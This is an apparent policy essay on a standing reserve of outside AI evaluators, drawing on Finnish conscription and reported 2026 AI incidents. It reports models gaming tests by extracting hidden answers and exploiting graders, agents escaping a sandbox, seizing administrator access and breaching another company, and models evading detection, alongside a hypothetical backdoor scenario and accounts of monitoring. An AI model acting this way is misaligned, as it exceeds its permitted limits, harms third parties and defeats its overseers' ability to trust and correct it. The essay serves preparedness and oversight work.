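# A standing reserve of outside AI evaluators on the Finnish and South Korean model

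## What a reserve of outside AI evaluators would be

A standing reserve of outside AI evaluators is a proposed body of specialists who would keep their ordinary jobs, draw no salary from the reserve between call-ups, and report for duty when a serious incident involving an AI system overwhelmed those who normally respond. The proposal is modelled on the armies of Finland and South Korea, which draw most of their wartime strength from former conscripts who have returned to civilian life. No reserve of AI evaluators is known to have been called up, so the case for one rests largely on how other reserves have performed and on how closely testing an AI system resembles soldiering, flood relief or repairing a hacked network.

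An evaluator tests what an AI system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards hold. Many evaluators work for AI developers, but an outside evaluator works for someone other than the developer of the system being tested. The British government's AI Security Institute, for example, tests leading systems for weak safeguards and security risks before and after release, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The nonprofit METR does similar work and takes no payment for it, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and tokens, the units developers use to measure usage.

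Red-teaming is evaluating a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or misbehave. For example, an evaluator might measure how well a model writes software, then red-team it by trying to trick it into sabotaging that software.

### An ordinary test before release

On June 26 METR (2026) published its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model then awaiting release. OpenAI let METR use the finished model and a second version that METR calls "railfree", presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. OpenAI also supplied a set-up guide and answered a questionnaire about risk.

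METR then gave the model a suite of software tasks, in order to estimate its "50% time horizon". eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* explains this as the time a human would need for tasks that an AI agent completes half the time. (An agent, in the AI Safety Institute's description, makes longer-term plans, works semi-autonomously and uses tools such as web browsers. The institute has since changed "Safety" in its name to "Security".)

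METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating at a higher rate than any public model it had run on the same testing software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in another it put exploits in its interim submissions to learn about the hidden tests. The result depended on how METR scored these attempts. Counting them as failures gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well past the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

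METR regarded none of the three as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not fully automate AI research. Much of the skill in this job is therefore in reading what a model did and deciding what should count. Someone who only knew how to run the test suite would have gotten a number without knowing that another defensible reading put it more than twenty times higher.

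The test also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account. METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public against relying on the exercise as formal oversight. Pre-release testing in Britain is also voluntary for developers. In August, eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended that arrangement without ruling out legislation.

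### When something has already gone wrong

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside the limits its operators set. The term includes events less severe than a catastrophe, for which *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) sets the threshold at dozens of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. It also includes events that happen out of public view. For example, the AI Security Institute has issued an incident report on an agent's unsanctioned behaviour during a routine cyber evaluation.

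Official definitions of AI incident response can leave out incidents that call for evaluators. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI in American national security, defines the term by degraded performance and lost or leaked data, whether by accident or attack. That leaves out a case in which an intruder uses a model to break into a hospital's computer systems while the model itself works normally and leaks nothing, even though responders would want to reach evaluators within the hour.

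*Building AI Surge Capacity* (Institute for Law & AI, 2025), by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues from three research organisations, gives a fuller account of the work. It studies how the American government could bring in outside experts during a crisis. In one hypothetical scenario, an AI system protects regional power grids from cyber-attack. Power flows begin to fluctuate while the system reports no problems, and operators notice that it no longer flags a kind of intrusion it used to catch. Leaving it running may help an attacker, but switching it off would remove their automated defences when they may be under attack.

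The experts in the scenario first look for the cause. They go through system logs, rule out sabotage by an insider, study the model's pattern of decisions, and search its development history for signs of tampering. They come to suspect a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on.

They also have to judge what the system can still do, which means probing the model to map the backdoor's triggers and reach, and working out how to recognise the same flaw in other infrastructure. The GPT-5.6 Sol test suggests how hard this could be. METR could publish an estimate of between 11 and 270 hours and explain why it trusted neither end of the range, but an answer like that, however justified, is less useful to a grid operator who must decide tonight whether to shut the system down.

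Someone must then check that the fix works, and the absence of visible misbehaviour is weak evidence that it does. GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour mildly reassured METR because it suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. A later model that misbehaved much less might worry METR more, since it could have learned to evade detection. METR adds that an ordinary pre-release test cannot settle whether it had, and that doing so requires deep access to a developer's internal systems. The experts in the power-grid scenario likewise may be unable to guarantee that they have removed the backdoor completely, so they design manual overrides and a kill switch and plan to replace the whole system.

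Good testers will not necessarily be good responders, because beyond these technical jobs, responders do a good deal of work that pre-release testers seldom encounter. *SoK* (2026), a study of AI security in critical infrastructure, includes quarantine, the preservation of evidence, manual fallback, legal reporting and coordination with vendors. It also treats prompts, tool permissions and decision authority as subjects of investigation, along with the model. The Institute for Law & AI regards red-teaming as valuable mainly before a crisis, and wants responders who can quickly apply the same skills to live diagnosis.

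Neither would help much in some incidents. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates cases in which regaining control of an AI system would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, it recommends investing beforehand in resilience, to limit what such a system could attack. Evaluators who arrive on the third day would be useful mainly in the costly cases.

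### Why permanent staff run short

Surge capacity means extra qualified people who can start work within days when permanent staff are too few. For example, an institute with 40 evaluators whose scheduled tests fill nine-tenths of their time has the equivalent of four people to spare (the numbers are invented). An incident that requires 20 people for three weeks leaves it 16 short, and it can find those 16 only by dropping tests of models that developers may release anyway. Hiring 16 more permanent staff would close the gap, but the institute would pay for 832 person-weeks of work a year to cover a shortfall of 48.

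That calculation overstates the reserve's advantage, because the extra staff would spend the other 49 weeks testing more models. But it also leaves out the further work an incident creates. In several of the Institute for Law & AI's seven scenarios, the experts must find out whether other AI systems have the same fault.

The institute argues more broadly for bringing in specialists when a crisis starts, because keeping hundreds of them on staff at private-sector salaries would cost more than federal budgets could cover. The most current knowledge usually sits with people working on the newest systems, most of them outside government, and nobody knows in advance which specialists a given crisis will require. An unprepared American agency also can't hire them quickly enough once the crisis begins. Even expedited hiring routinely takes three to six months, and a Top Secret clearance with access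 to the most restricted intelligence takes at least six months, often closer to a year or more.

Better prevention would reduce the number of emergencies but not eliminate them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that advanced AI should be expected to cause some incidents even with safeguards in place. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to rate which government capabilities would be usable in time in a range of hypothetical AI crises. They judged that, in the great majority of cases, a capability would not be ready without active preparation. The gap looked widest in crises where humans lose control of an AI system or someone uses AI to concentrate power. They acknowledge that this evidence is thin, since they had rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and did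 the rating within their own team.

### The five parts of the proposal

The reserve begins with a vetted roster. Its managers check members' skills, conflicts of interest and, for work involving state secrets, security clearances in advance. The roster has to record each member's specialty, because "AI expert" is too broad. The Institute for Law & AI sorts the relevant experts into eight groups, including one for model evaluation and red-teaming and others for hardware, data forensics and defence against attacks on models.

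Members keep their civilian jobs. For an army this is mostly a way to save money, but the AI version depends on private employers to keep members' skills up to date. This works only for members whose daily work stays close to current AI systems.

Reservists enter service when they receive a call-up, which may be an order or a request. The state pays them only for days on duty, and its only other cost is running the roster.

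They periodically attend a refresher exercise, a short training period that restores and tests skills they learned earlier. Because they come from a dozen employers, the exercise also has to teach them who gives orders to whom. Former American officials told the institute that civilian reserves are especially prone to coordination failures.

Finally, a reserve needs a rule for who may call people up and on what grounds. This may be the least developed part. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger any emergency response. A call-up rule also gives its holder power only over reservists, not over the company whose model has gone wrong, so evaluators could arrive within a day and then have to wait for the company's permission to examine the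 model.

Versions of the idea are already circulating in Washington. The White House has ordered officials to start setting up a reserve of non-governmental AI talent for national security, and the Institute for Law & AI has proposed a National AI Reserve Corps. The advocacy group ARI argues in *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* that Congress should write a similar reserve into law.

An unpaid reserve is easily confused with a retainer, which is a standing agreement to be available, with or without a fee. If the state pays a fee, it can set conditions in return, such as a maximum response time or a ban on conflicting work. The Institute for Law & AI also describes a "zero-hour" arrangement, under which experts obtain clearance in advance and bill only for the hours they serve. Financially, this is very close to an unpaid reserve. In both cases, the state saves the standby fee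 but loses the leverage over experts that the fee would have given it.

Finland and South Korea require most men by law to do military service, and the obligation continues in the reserve. A Finn who ignores a call-up without good reason commits an offence. An evaluator reserve would be civilian and voluntary, so an AI researcher who ignored a request to serve would face no legal penalty. Any success the two armies have in getting people to report is therefore weaker evidence for an evaluator reserve than the similar structure suggests.

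### Five tests for any reserve

Armies, disaster services and volunteer cyber units all claim they can call up part-time members for full-time work at short notice, but they differ in most other ways. We can compare them by asking five questions.

The length of a roster is a poor guide to how many members will turn up, since some may refuse, fall ill or be abroad. The reserve may also double count people whose regular employers will need them in the same emergency. The Institute for Law & AI expects employers to resist lending people out precisely when a crisis makes their expertise valuable in-house.

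The reserve's response time should be measured from the call to the first useful work. American agencies normally take a few weeks just to give a newcomer computers and accounts, and an evaluator without access to the model or the logs does not yet add capacity.

Reservists may have forgotten what they once knew, or they may remember all of it but find that the systems have changed. These problems call for different kinds of refresher.

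The length of a call-up is an open question. Some investigations will take more than three days, but an employer who gladly gives up a senior researcher for three days may be less willing in week five.

A reserve needs funding for exercises and for security clearances, which start above $5,000 each in the United States at Top Secret level. Someone also has to cover the difference between a government day rate and a salary at an AI company, and do without the reservist's ordinary work in the meantime. If the state pays for none of this, the employer or the reservist has to.

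## The AI incidents of 2026 and the help they required

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI models could exploit security flaws, the models broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and datasets. The models were looking for the answers to the test, and nobody had told them to break in. The breach is a good case for judging a reserve because both companies published dated accounts of it and OpenAI brought in outside evaluators as well as network specialists.

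### Warnings from May to July

The test, called ExploitGym, ran in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept the models off the internet. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it applies to released models to find out what the models could do without them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. Some came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon METR had struggled to measure in June.

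The trouble began during training, two months before the breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on May 12 an agent left a note in a store of software packages, asking other agents for a missing file. Agents that should have worked alone gradually began using the store as a message board, and by May 26 some had found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access around then, but the people who later had to respond did not learn what this activity meant.

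OpenAI's technical report on the breach describes two better chances its staff had to intervene. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that agents were using the package store to exchange messages, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On July 4 the agents' heavy use knocked the store offline. Responders investigated the next day, found that agents had taken administrator control of the store, and shut it down. They also revoked the agents' credentials, made repairs and told the supplier about the flaw.

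Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By July 8 the agents had a new message board and were back on the internet. Over the next few days they found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and used them to get into the company's systems. They ran code on dozens of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts, in hindsight, that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

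A reserve, however large, would have been little use in these weeks, because nobody in charge saw an emergency to call it for. The lack of clear thresholds that Somani and colleagues had found in 2025 had practical consequences here. The responders on June 27 already had the important fact, but they needed someone to recognise that agents coordinating through a channel nobody had given them was more serious than the network traffic they produced. An evaluator on the on-call rota might have recognised this.

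### Who responded, and how fast

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, when the language-model system it uses to sort security alerts flagged the attack. The attack had spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. By July 16, when Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had fixed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and begun replacing credentials. It had also reported the intrusion to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

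OpenAI did not either. The next day it asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the breach had affected its own data. On July 19 another alert set off an investigation inside OpenAI, and on July 20 its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with a third company. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own clean-up, and the two companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident.

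The companies' published dates give these intervals:

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI team notices messages and forbidden internet access (late May) | OpenAI links its models to the breach (July 20) | about 8 weeks |
| Agents first extract secrets from Hugging Face's servers (July 11) | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion (July 16) | 5 days |
| Alert at OpenAI (July 19) | OpenAI links its models to the breach (July 20) | 1 day |
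| Alert at OpenAI (July 19) | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model (July 25) | 6 days |
| OpenAI discloses its role (July 21) | OpenAI and the outside evaluators publish their reports (August 26) | 36 days |

OpenAI used outsiders for two jobs. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, checked OpenAI's reconstruction of what the models had done in OpenAI's network and Hugging Face's. In a July 29 update to the statement disclosing its own role, OpenAI (2026) wrote that CrowdStrike, which was assisting its outside lawyers, had been involved "since the early days". The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research assessed the models' behaviour. OpenAI did not publish their start date. On July 24, when Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more details, OpenAI would say only that it was conducting a review with external advisers, and gave no timeline.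 It named METR and Redwood Research in the July 29 update.

The evaluators' part of the work was to explain why the models had behaved as they did. OpenAI's own investigation of this involved searching the records of millions of model runs, partly with automated monitors. It found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already gotten the right answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader would also check how they had found the answer. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check, so days of the intrusion could not have improved their scores.

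A network specialist could trace every step of that attack without discovering the reason for it. This is the best evidence from the case that an AI incident needs evaluators as well as the people who normally respond to hacks.

It is much weaker evidence that there were too few of them. More readers might have shortened the 36 days between OpenAI's disclosure and the final reports, but neither company has blamed the delay on a lack of people. By the time OpenAI knew its models were responsible, Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its side. The urgent work that remained was inside OpenAI, where, in the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Reservists without knowledge of OpenAI's systems would have had difficulty doing that.

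Hugging Face initially lacked a usable model. It wanted AI agents to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events and reconstruct what had happened. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the guardrails could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on its own machines. It reports that the work then took hours instead of the usual days.

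A team of reservists would have run into the same refusals unless someone had arranged access for them beforehand. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models, and reservists would need the same access before any call-up. The speed of the analysis also affects how large a reserve should be. If AI agents can do days of log-reading in hours, each incident needs fewer people for that task. The evaluators' work may not shrink as much, because an explanation of why a model did something is harder to check than a timeline.

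METR and Redwood Research could examine the models' behaviour because OpenAI let them. The Record noted that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw its complaint to law enforcement once OpenAI had come forward, and that the incident was likely to raise questions about liability and disclosure. A call-up order would not have given a group of evaluators the legal authority to make OpenAI hand over records, though a criminal investigation might have forced it to.

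### Stopping the models to buy time

In response to the breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, for the latest models it planned to release. During the pause, it moved staff to security, safety and alignment. On August 26 its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Much of the company's surge capacity therefore came from its own employees, who knew its systems and needed no new permissions.

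It paused work again from September 20 to October 1, this time both training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited internet access. It described these events in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*.

A reserve is more likely to be useful when the developer has paused the model. Evaluators who arrive three days into a pause can still examine the model before it runs again, whereas three days into the Hugging Face intrusion the agents had already taken what they could. But developers have strong reasons to keep pauses short. OpenAI says its summer measures significantly hindered frontier research, and the September pause lasted eleven days. An American agency that took its usual few weeks to issue computers and accounts would not have had its reservists ready before the models were running again.

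### Evaluators short of time and access

The breach also drew attention to evaluators' ordinary working conditions. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days to study a model before release, down from weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model with other testers. The developer capped its use, so they could not run large tests in the time they had.

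Hardly any of the complaints are about headcount, although the headline suggests a shortage of people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer lets outside testers send a model a total of 20,000 requests a day, and five testers already use all of them. If 20 reservists join, each tester's share falls from 4,000 requests to 800, and the model is tested no more than before. The reservists would help only if the developer raised the cap, and a higher cap would also let the original five do more.

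Computing costs also rise with the size of a test, and an unpaid reserve brings no computing power. Some test material is expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, built on serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal said that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Information about 50 flaws would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, before the cost of running the test.

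Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, attributed most of these problems, including the short deadlines and limited connections, to the voluntary basis of the work. Developers choose to give access to their private models, so evaluators "have to stay on their good side". If Chan is right, a legal right of access would improve pre-release testing more than any number of reservists could. It would also make reservists more useful, because they would no longer have to wait their turn for the same connection.

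Extra people could still help by reading transcripts. METR had to decide which of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts counted as cheating, which takes hours of skilled work but uses none of the developer's quota once the test runs are finished. Chan also worries that models increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is testing them, which suggests that such judgements will take up a growing share of the work. Another reason to expect this is that many leading models now score too well on the older tests for the scores to tell evaluators much. A reserve made up mainly of experienced transcript readers would at least add something that money and access cannot immediately replace.

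Outside tests can also come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of the evaluation company Apollo Research, argued after the breach that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing. The Hugging Face case fits that argument, since the model chiefly responsible was never going to reach the stage at which outside evaluators usually see one. Embedded assessors with continuing access inside the company could have seen it earlier, but reservists waiting for a call could not.

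### Breach responders who turned victims away

Evidence of a shortage is better in a related profession, incident response. Companies hire incident responders after a hack to find the intruder, remove them and restore the systems. In autumn 2026 many incident response firms ran out of staff.

Guy Segal, the chief executive of the Israeli firm Sygnia, told Reuters that its teams were already overworked on October 29 when a client in Asia reported a breach. An American company facing a ransom demand, a cryptocurrency company and several European companies called the same day, and Sygnia turned them all away. Segal said it had rejected as many victims that day as from January through June. The American company decided to pay the ransom, but the criminals replied that they were too busy and would return when they had capacity.

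Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms, and Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026) carries the results. Most reported large increases in October, though the figures vary a good deal:

| Firm | Change in October 2026 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Sygnia | Attacks tripled | October 2025 |
| Cisco | Incidents more than doubled | 2026 average |
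| Kroll | Incidents up 72% | October 2025 |
| LevelBlue | Incidents up 60% | October 2025 |
| Rapid7 | Incidents up 41%, severe incidents level | October 2025 |
| Booz Allen Hamilton | Incidents up 27% | October 2025 |
| Sophos | Incidents flat, billable hours up 23% | October 2025 |
| Huntress | Incidents flat | October 2025 |

These firms sell incident response, so they have some interest in describing demand as overwhelming, and they do not all count the same thing. Christiaan Beek of Rapid7 was wary of the claim that hackers with AI were overwhelming defenders, since the growth Rapid7 saw was in lower-level intrusions. If the number of cases at Sophos stayed the same while the hours rose by 23%, each case took 23% more work on average, and a firm can run out of people that way without any additional clients.

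NBC News also reported on November 9 that some organisations seeking emergency help had failed to get it, according to executives at Mandiant, CrowdStrike and Kroll. *Incident Responders Report Capacity Strain; Research Tracks AI Intrusions* (EconoTimes, 2026), which summarises the story, notes that NBC gave no count. Later that month, *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) reported that Greg Davison spent a weekend taking calls from companies under attack and found that the response firms he tried were at capacity. The insurance broker Marsh said that incidents were growing faster than firms could hire and train responders.

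AI's part in this is less certain. Experts told Reuters that freely available AI agents had made hackers much more effective, but EconoTimes cautions that the reports do not establish that AI caused the wider workload. It cites Google's finding, from investigations in 2025, that human mistakes and weak systems still caused most successful intrusions. The cause hardly matters for a reserve, because the victims needed help either way.

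Whether a reserve could have provided that help depends on where its members worked. The October surge reached the United States, Israel, Europe and Japan at about the same time. A reserve of people from Sygnia, Kroll and Cisco would have called them away from victims they were already helping. It would have increased the total number of responders only by drawing on qualified people in other jobs, such as former responders who had moved into teaching or management. Even they may have had little time or energy to spare by then. *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines* (Sabin, 2026) described defenders at the end of October as pummelled by attacks, newly found flaws and false alarms.

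CrowdStrike illustrates the double-counting problem. It was available to OpenAI in July, but by November its executives were among those who told NBC that some victims could not get help. Had the Hugging Face breach happened in late October, OpenAI might have had to compete for the same specialists, although a large client would probably have done better than most. Marsh says that clients with retainers may get priority, and that a firm on an insurer's list of approved responders will not necessarily have anyone free. Government planners could easily make the insurers' mistake with a roster of evaluators.

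The shortage of incident responders does not prove that evaluators are scarce too, because responders repair networks, and many of them would not know how to investigate why a model had started cheating. Unlike the October surge, the July breach came from one developer, so evaluators elsewhere were presumably free to help. But many of them work for OpenAI's competitors, and OpenAI would have had obvious reasons not to show them its unreleased models.

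More staff may not be enough, even for networks. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, argue that security teams will have to make structural changes to handle the workload (Jones, *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, December 2, 2026).

### Half an hour to decide

Since the breach, OpenAI has changed the rules for its own responders. Its monitors now automatically page researchers and security engineers when they detect dangerous or misaligned behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also writing clearer rules about which teams must respond, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. It eventually wants severe cases to trigger a shutdown automatically.

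The 30-minute rule changes what happens when nobody is sure. On June 27 the alert was genuine, but the on-call staff let the run continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, a genuine alert would have required them to stop the run if it had counted as severe. Hugging Face has made a simpler change and now ensures that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

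Better monitoring might have mattered even more than the rules. OpenAI had a system for reading its models' chain of thought but did not run it on the evaluations involved in the breach. The company estimates that the current version of the system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models got into Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol with tools.

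No reserve can meet a 30-minute deadline, but its members could help decide whether to restart a stopped run. At one point in the July breach, that might have changed the outcome. On July 5 OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of its package store. It repaired the security flaws and restarted the evaluations two days later, without understanding what the agents had been using the store for. Two or three outside evaluators could have spent those two days reading the agents' messages, and they might well have advised against restarting. OpenAI's own evaluators could have done the same and started sooner.

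Outsiders can take part in such a decision only if someone tells them it needs to be made. A legal duty to report incidents would help, but its effect would depend on which event started the reporting period. If developers had 72 hours from discovering that their models had harmed another company, OpenAI would have complied easily, since it told Hugging Face on the day it discovered its models were responsible and told the public a day later. If the 72 hours had instead started when OpenAI learned that its agents had seized control of an internal system, a report would have been due by July 8, three days before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

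## Finland: reservists assigned to a post and refreshed at intervals

Finnish conscripts serve for less than a year before joining the reserve. Finland's parliament has had to set rules that an evaluator reserve would also need, including how much notice people get, how long they must stay, what they earn and which employers may keep their staff. But Finland built its system for a large war, and the AI incidents of 2026 look more like the stray drones that led Finland to call up reservists that April.

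### One recruit's path

About 12,500 recruits began service on July 6, 2026, according to the Finnish Defence Forces' *Contingent 2/26 to start service in a new era* (2026). Suppose one of them was Aleksi, an invented 19-year-old who is good with computers. Service lasts 165, 255 or 347 days, according to *Toimenpidealoite varusmiesten päivärahan nostamisesta* (Rasinkangas, 2026), a parliamentary motion to raise conscripts' daily allowance. If the army wants Aleksi for a signals job that needs special skills, he serves 255 days and goes home in mid-March 2027.

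The *Conscription Act* (2008), published in English translation by the Finnish Ministry of Defence, divides this time into stages. Aleksi first learns basic soldiering, then his special job, and finally practises that job as part of a wartime unit.

When a conscript finishes his service, the army gives him a post in a wartime unit. The Finnish Government describes how this works in *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle laeiksi asevelvollisuuslain 2 ja 49 §:n, vapaaehtoisesta maanpuolustuksesta annetun* (2025), the bill that raised reservists' age limit. The army tries to keep squads together and may later move a whole unit to a new wartime task. It fills gaps with individuals chosen for their military training, civilian skills and general suitability. Soldiers fresh from service go to front-line units, which the army would set up first and would have less time to train. Older reservists move to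 training, staff and support jobs.

Assigning evaluators to fixed posts would partly fix the coordination failures that former American officials described to the Institute for Law & AI. Five evaluators could form a team that always handles one developer's models. They could have clearances and accounts ready before any incident, and they would know who was in charge. But nobody knows in advance which developer's model will go wrong, so a reserve organised entirely this way would leave most of its teams idle during any one incident.

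Finland does not assign posts in advance to conscientious objectors who do civilian service. In a mobilisation, an authority that needed help would send the Civil Service Centre a request stating the task and the number of people, and the centre would prioritise the requests. An evaluator roster without posts would work in much the same way, so someone would have to sort through requests during the emergency.

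### Far more reservists than posts

The government puts the reserve at about 900,000 people and the wartime force at 280,000. At least 620,000 reservists therefore have no post, and the army would assign them one only if needed. Only reservists with an assigned wartime duty can be ordered to attend a refresher exercise, according to a Ministry of Defence statement reported by the news site Nordic Defence Sector.

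The total number of reservists has just started to grow. Until the end of 2025, ordinary soldiers left the reserve at 50, and non-commissioned officers and most officers at 60. Under the law in the Finnish Parliament's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 150/2025 vp* (2025), all of them now stay until the end of the year in which they turn 65, except those born in 1965 or earlier, who keep the old limits. Colonels and above stay for as long as they are fit to serve. The defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, expects about a million reservists by 2031, according to AFP's *Finland says to raise reservist age to 65* (2025).

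That is 125,000 more people than the old rules would have kept. The government acknowledges that the reform does not itself add any wartime posts, but the reform gives the army a wider choice of people for the posts it has. The army particularly wanted to keep older specialists in fields such as information technology, logistics and nursing, where military rank matters little.

A reserve of evaluators could report the same kind of growth. A hypothetical reserve with 60 prepared posts and 200 volunteers would still have a surge capacity of about 60 if another 100 people signed up. The extra volunteers could replace people who were ill or abroad, provided somebody had vetted them.

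### Days of training over a lifetime

The law limits how long a reservist must spend in refresher exercises. The limits in a 2016 amendment, Finlex's *Lag om ändring av värnpliktslagen* (2016), are twice those in the 2008 translation. The Finnish Ministry of Defence's *Puolustusministeriön asetus asevelvollisuuslaissa ja terveydenhuollon järjestämisessä puolustusvoimissa annetussa laissa tarkoitetuista etuuksista* (2025), a decree that took effect in July 2025, sets daily pay.

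| Reservist | Limit in 2008 | Current limit | Pay per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary soldier | 40 days | 80 days | €68.42 |
| Ordinary soldier trained for a job needing special skills | 75 days | 150 days | €68.42 |
| Non-commissioned officer | 100 days | 200 days | €71.85 |
| Officer | 100 days | 200 days | €75.27 |

These totals cover a whole reserve career. Aleksi could owe up to 150 days between 2027 and 2072, the year he turns 65, which averages a little over three days a year. Under the old age limit, the same 150 days would have covered a period ending in 2057, or nearly five days a year. The army can concentrate the days in the years when he holds a demanding post, and it may never use them all.

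A reservist who leads or trains a unit can do up to 20 extra days of exercises in a calendar year if the Defence Forces cannot do without them in that role and the reservist agrees. If the exercise falls in working hours, the employer must also agree in writing.

The Conscription Act gives separate purposes for the exercises, including maintaining the skills people learned as conscripts, which addresses skill decay, and teaching them what has changed in military defence since then, which addresses obsolescence. The exercises also drill whole units together and prepare people for harder jobs. An evaluator who tests models every week at work would need little training to maintain skills but a good deal of unit drill.

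Reservists do some of their learning at home. Corporal Frisk (2022), a blogger and reservist, described a course for non-commissioned officers with three refresher exercises spread over a year. Between exercises, the students wrote memos and prepared training stations for one another. The blogger got in only on the second attempt, so the army evidently had more applicants for this extra work than places. Evaluators could similarly read the transcripts of an old incident at home and meet later to compare conclusions.

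Reservists also train outside the compulsory system. Kosonen (2025), the executive director of the Finnish Reserve Officers' Federation, told parliament's Defence Committee that reservists take part in voluntary military exercises, attend courses run by the National Defence Training Association, and work on marksmanship, fitness and basic skills in their own clubs. A keen reservist therefore gets more practice than the legal limits suggest, though not necessarily the right kind. A writer in the defence magazine Maanpuolustaja (2026) argued that training had to anticipate changes in technology and cyber threats instead of following them years later.

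### Pay, leave and ways out

A reservist paid at the ordinary soldier's rate receives €2,052.60 for 30 days of service, plus a tax-free daily allowance. A hypothetical evaluator who normally earns €9,000 a month would lose nearly €7,000, not counting the allowance. According to the Union of Conscientious Objectors, which advises people who want to leave the reserve, employers must make up the difference only if a collective agreement requires it.

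An employer must give a reservist time off for a compulsory exercise and pay the cost of finding a replacement. A reservist can apply for exemption if the absence would cause the employer particularly serious harm, or for pressing family, financial, work or study reasons. An applicant must still report for the exercise if the authorities have not yet decided.

Ignoring a call-up is an offence, but a reservist can avoid refresher training by applying for "supplementary service", a civilian alternative that in practice lasts three days. The authorities approve these applications automatically, even when they arrive in the middle of an exercise. Anyone who chooses this alternative in peacetime is also exempt from military service in wartime.

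A record 3,808 people left in this way in 2022, the year Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the union describes the figures for 2023 to 2025 as high too. That is only about 0.4% of the reserve per year. The timing is more worrying, because the government has noticed that applications seem to rise and fall with the security situation. Some people are evidently counted in the reserve in quiet years and leave when service begins to look likely. Volunteer evaluators could leave even more easily, because they wouldn't have to apply.

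Payment might help retain some of them. In *Kirjallinen kysymys reserviläistoiminnan taloudellisista kannustimista*, Harjanne (2026), a Green member of parliament, suggested a fixed yearly payment of perhaps €250 to €750 for Finnish reservists who commit to a certain number of exercises and some level of readiness. Harjanne argued that the money would help with the cost of equipment and that a formal, paid commitment would make exercises easier to plan. For a well-paid evaluator, €750 would hardly matter as income, but a signed commitment might still make the roster more reliable.

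### Staff whom employers keep

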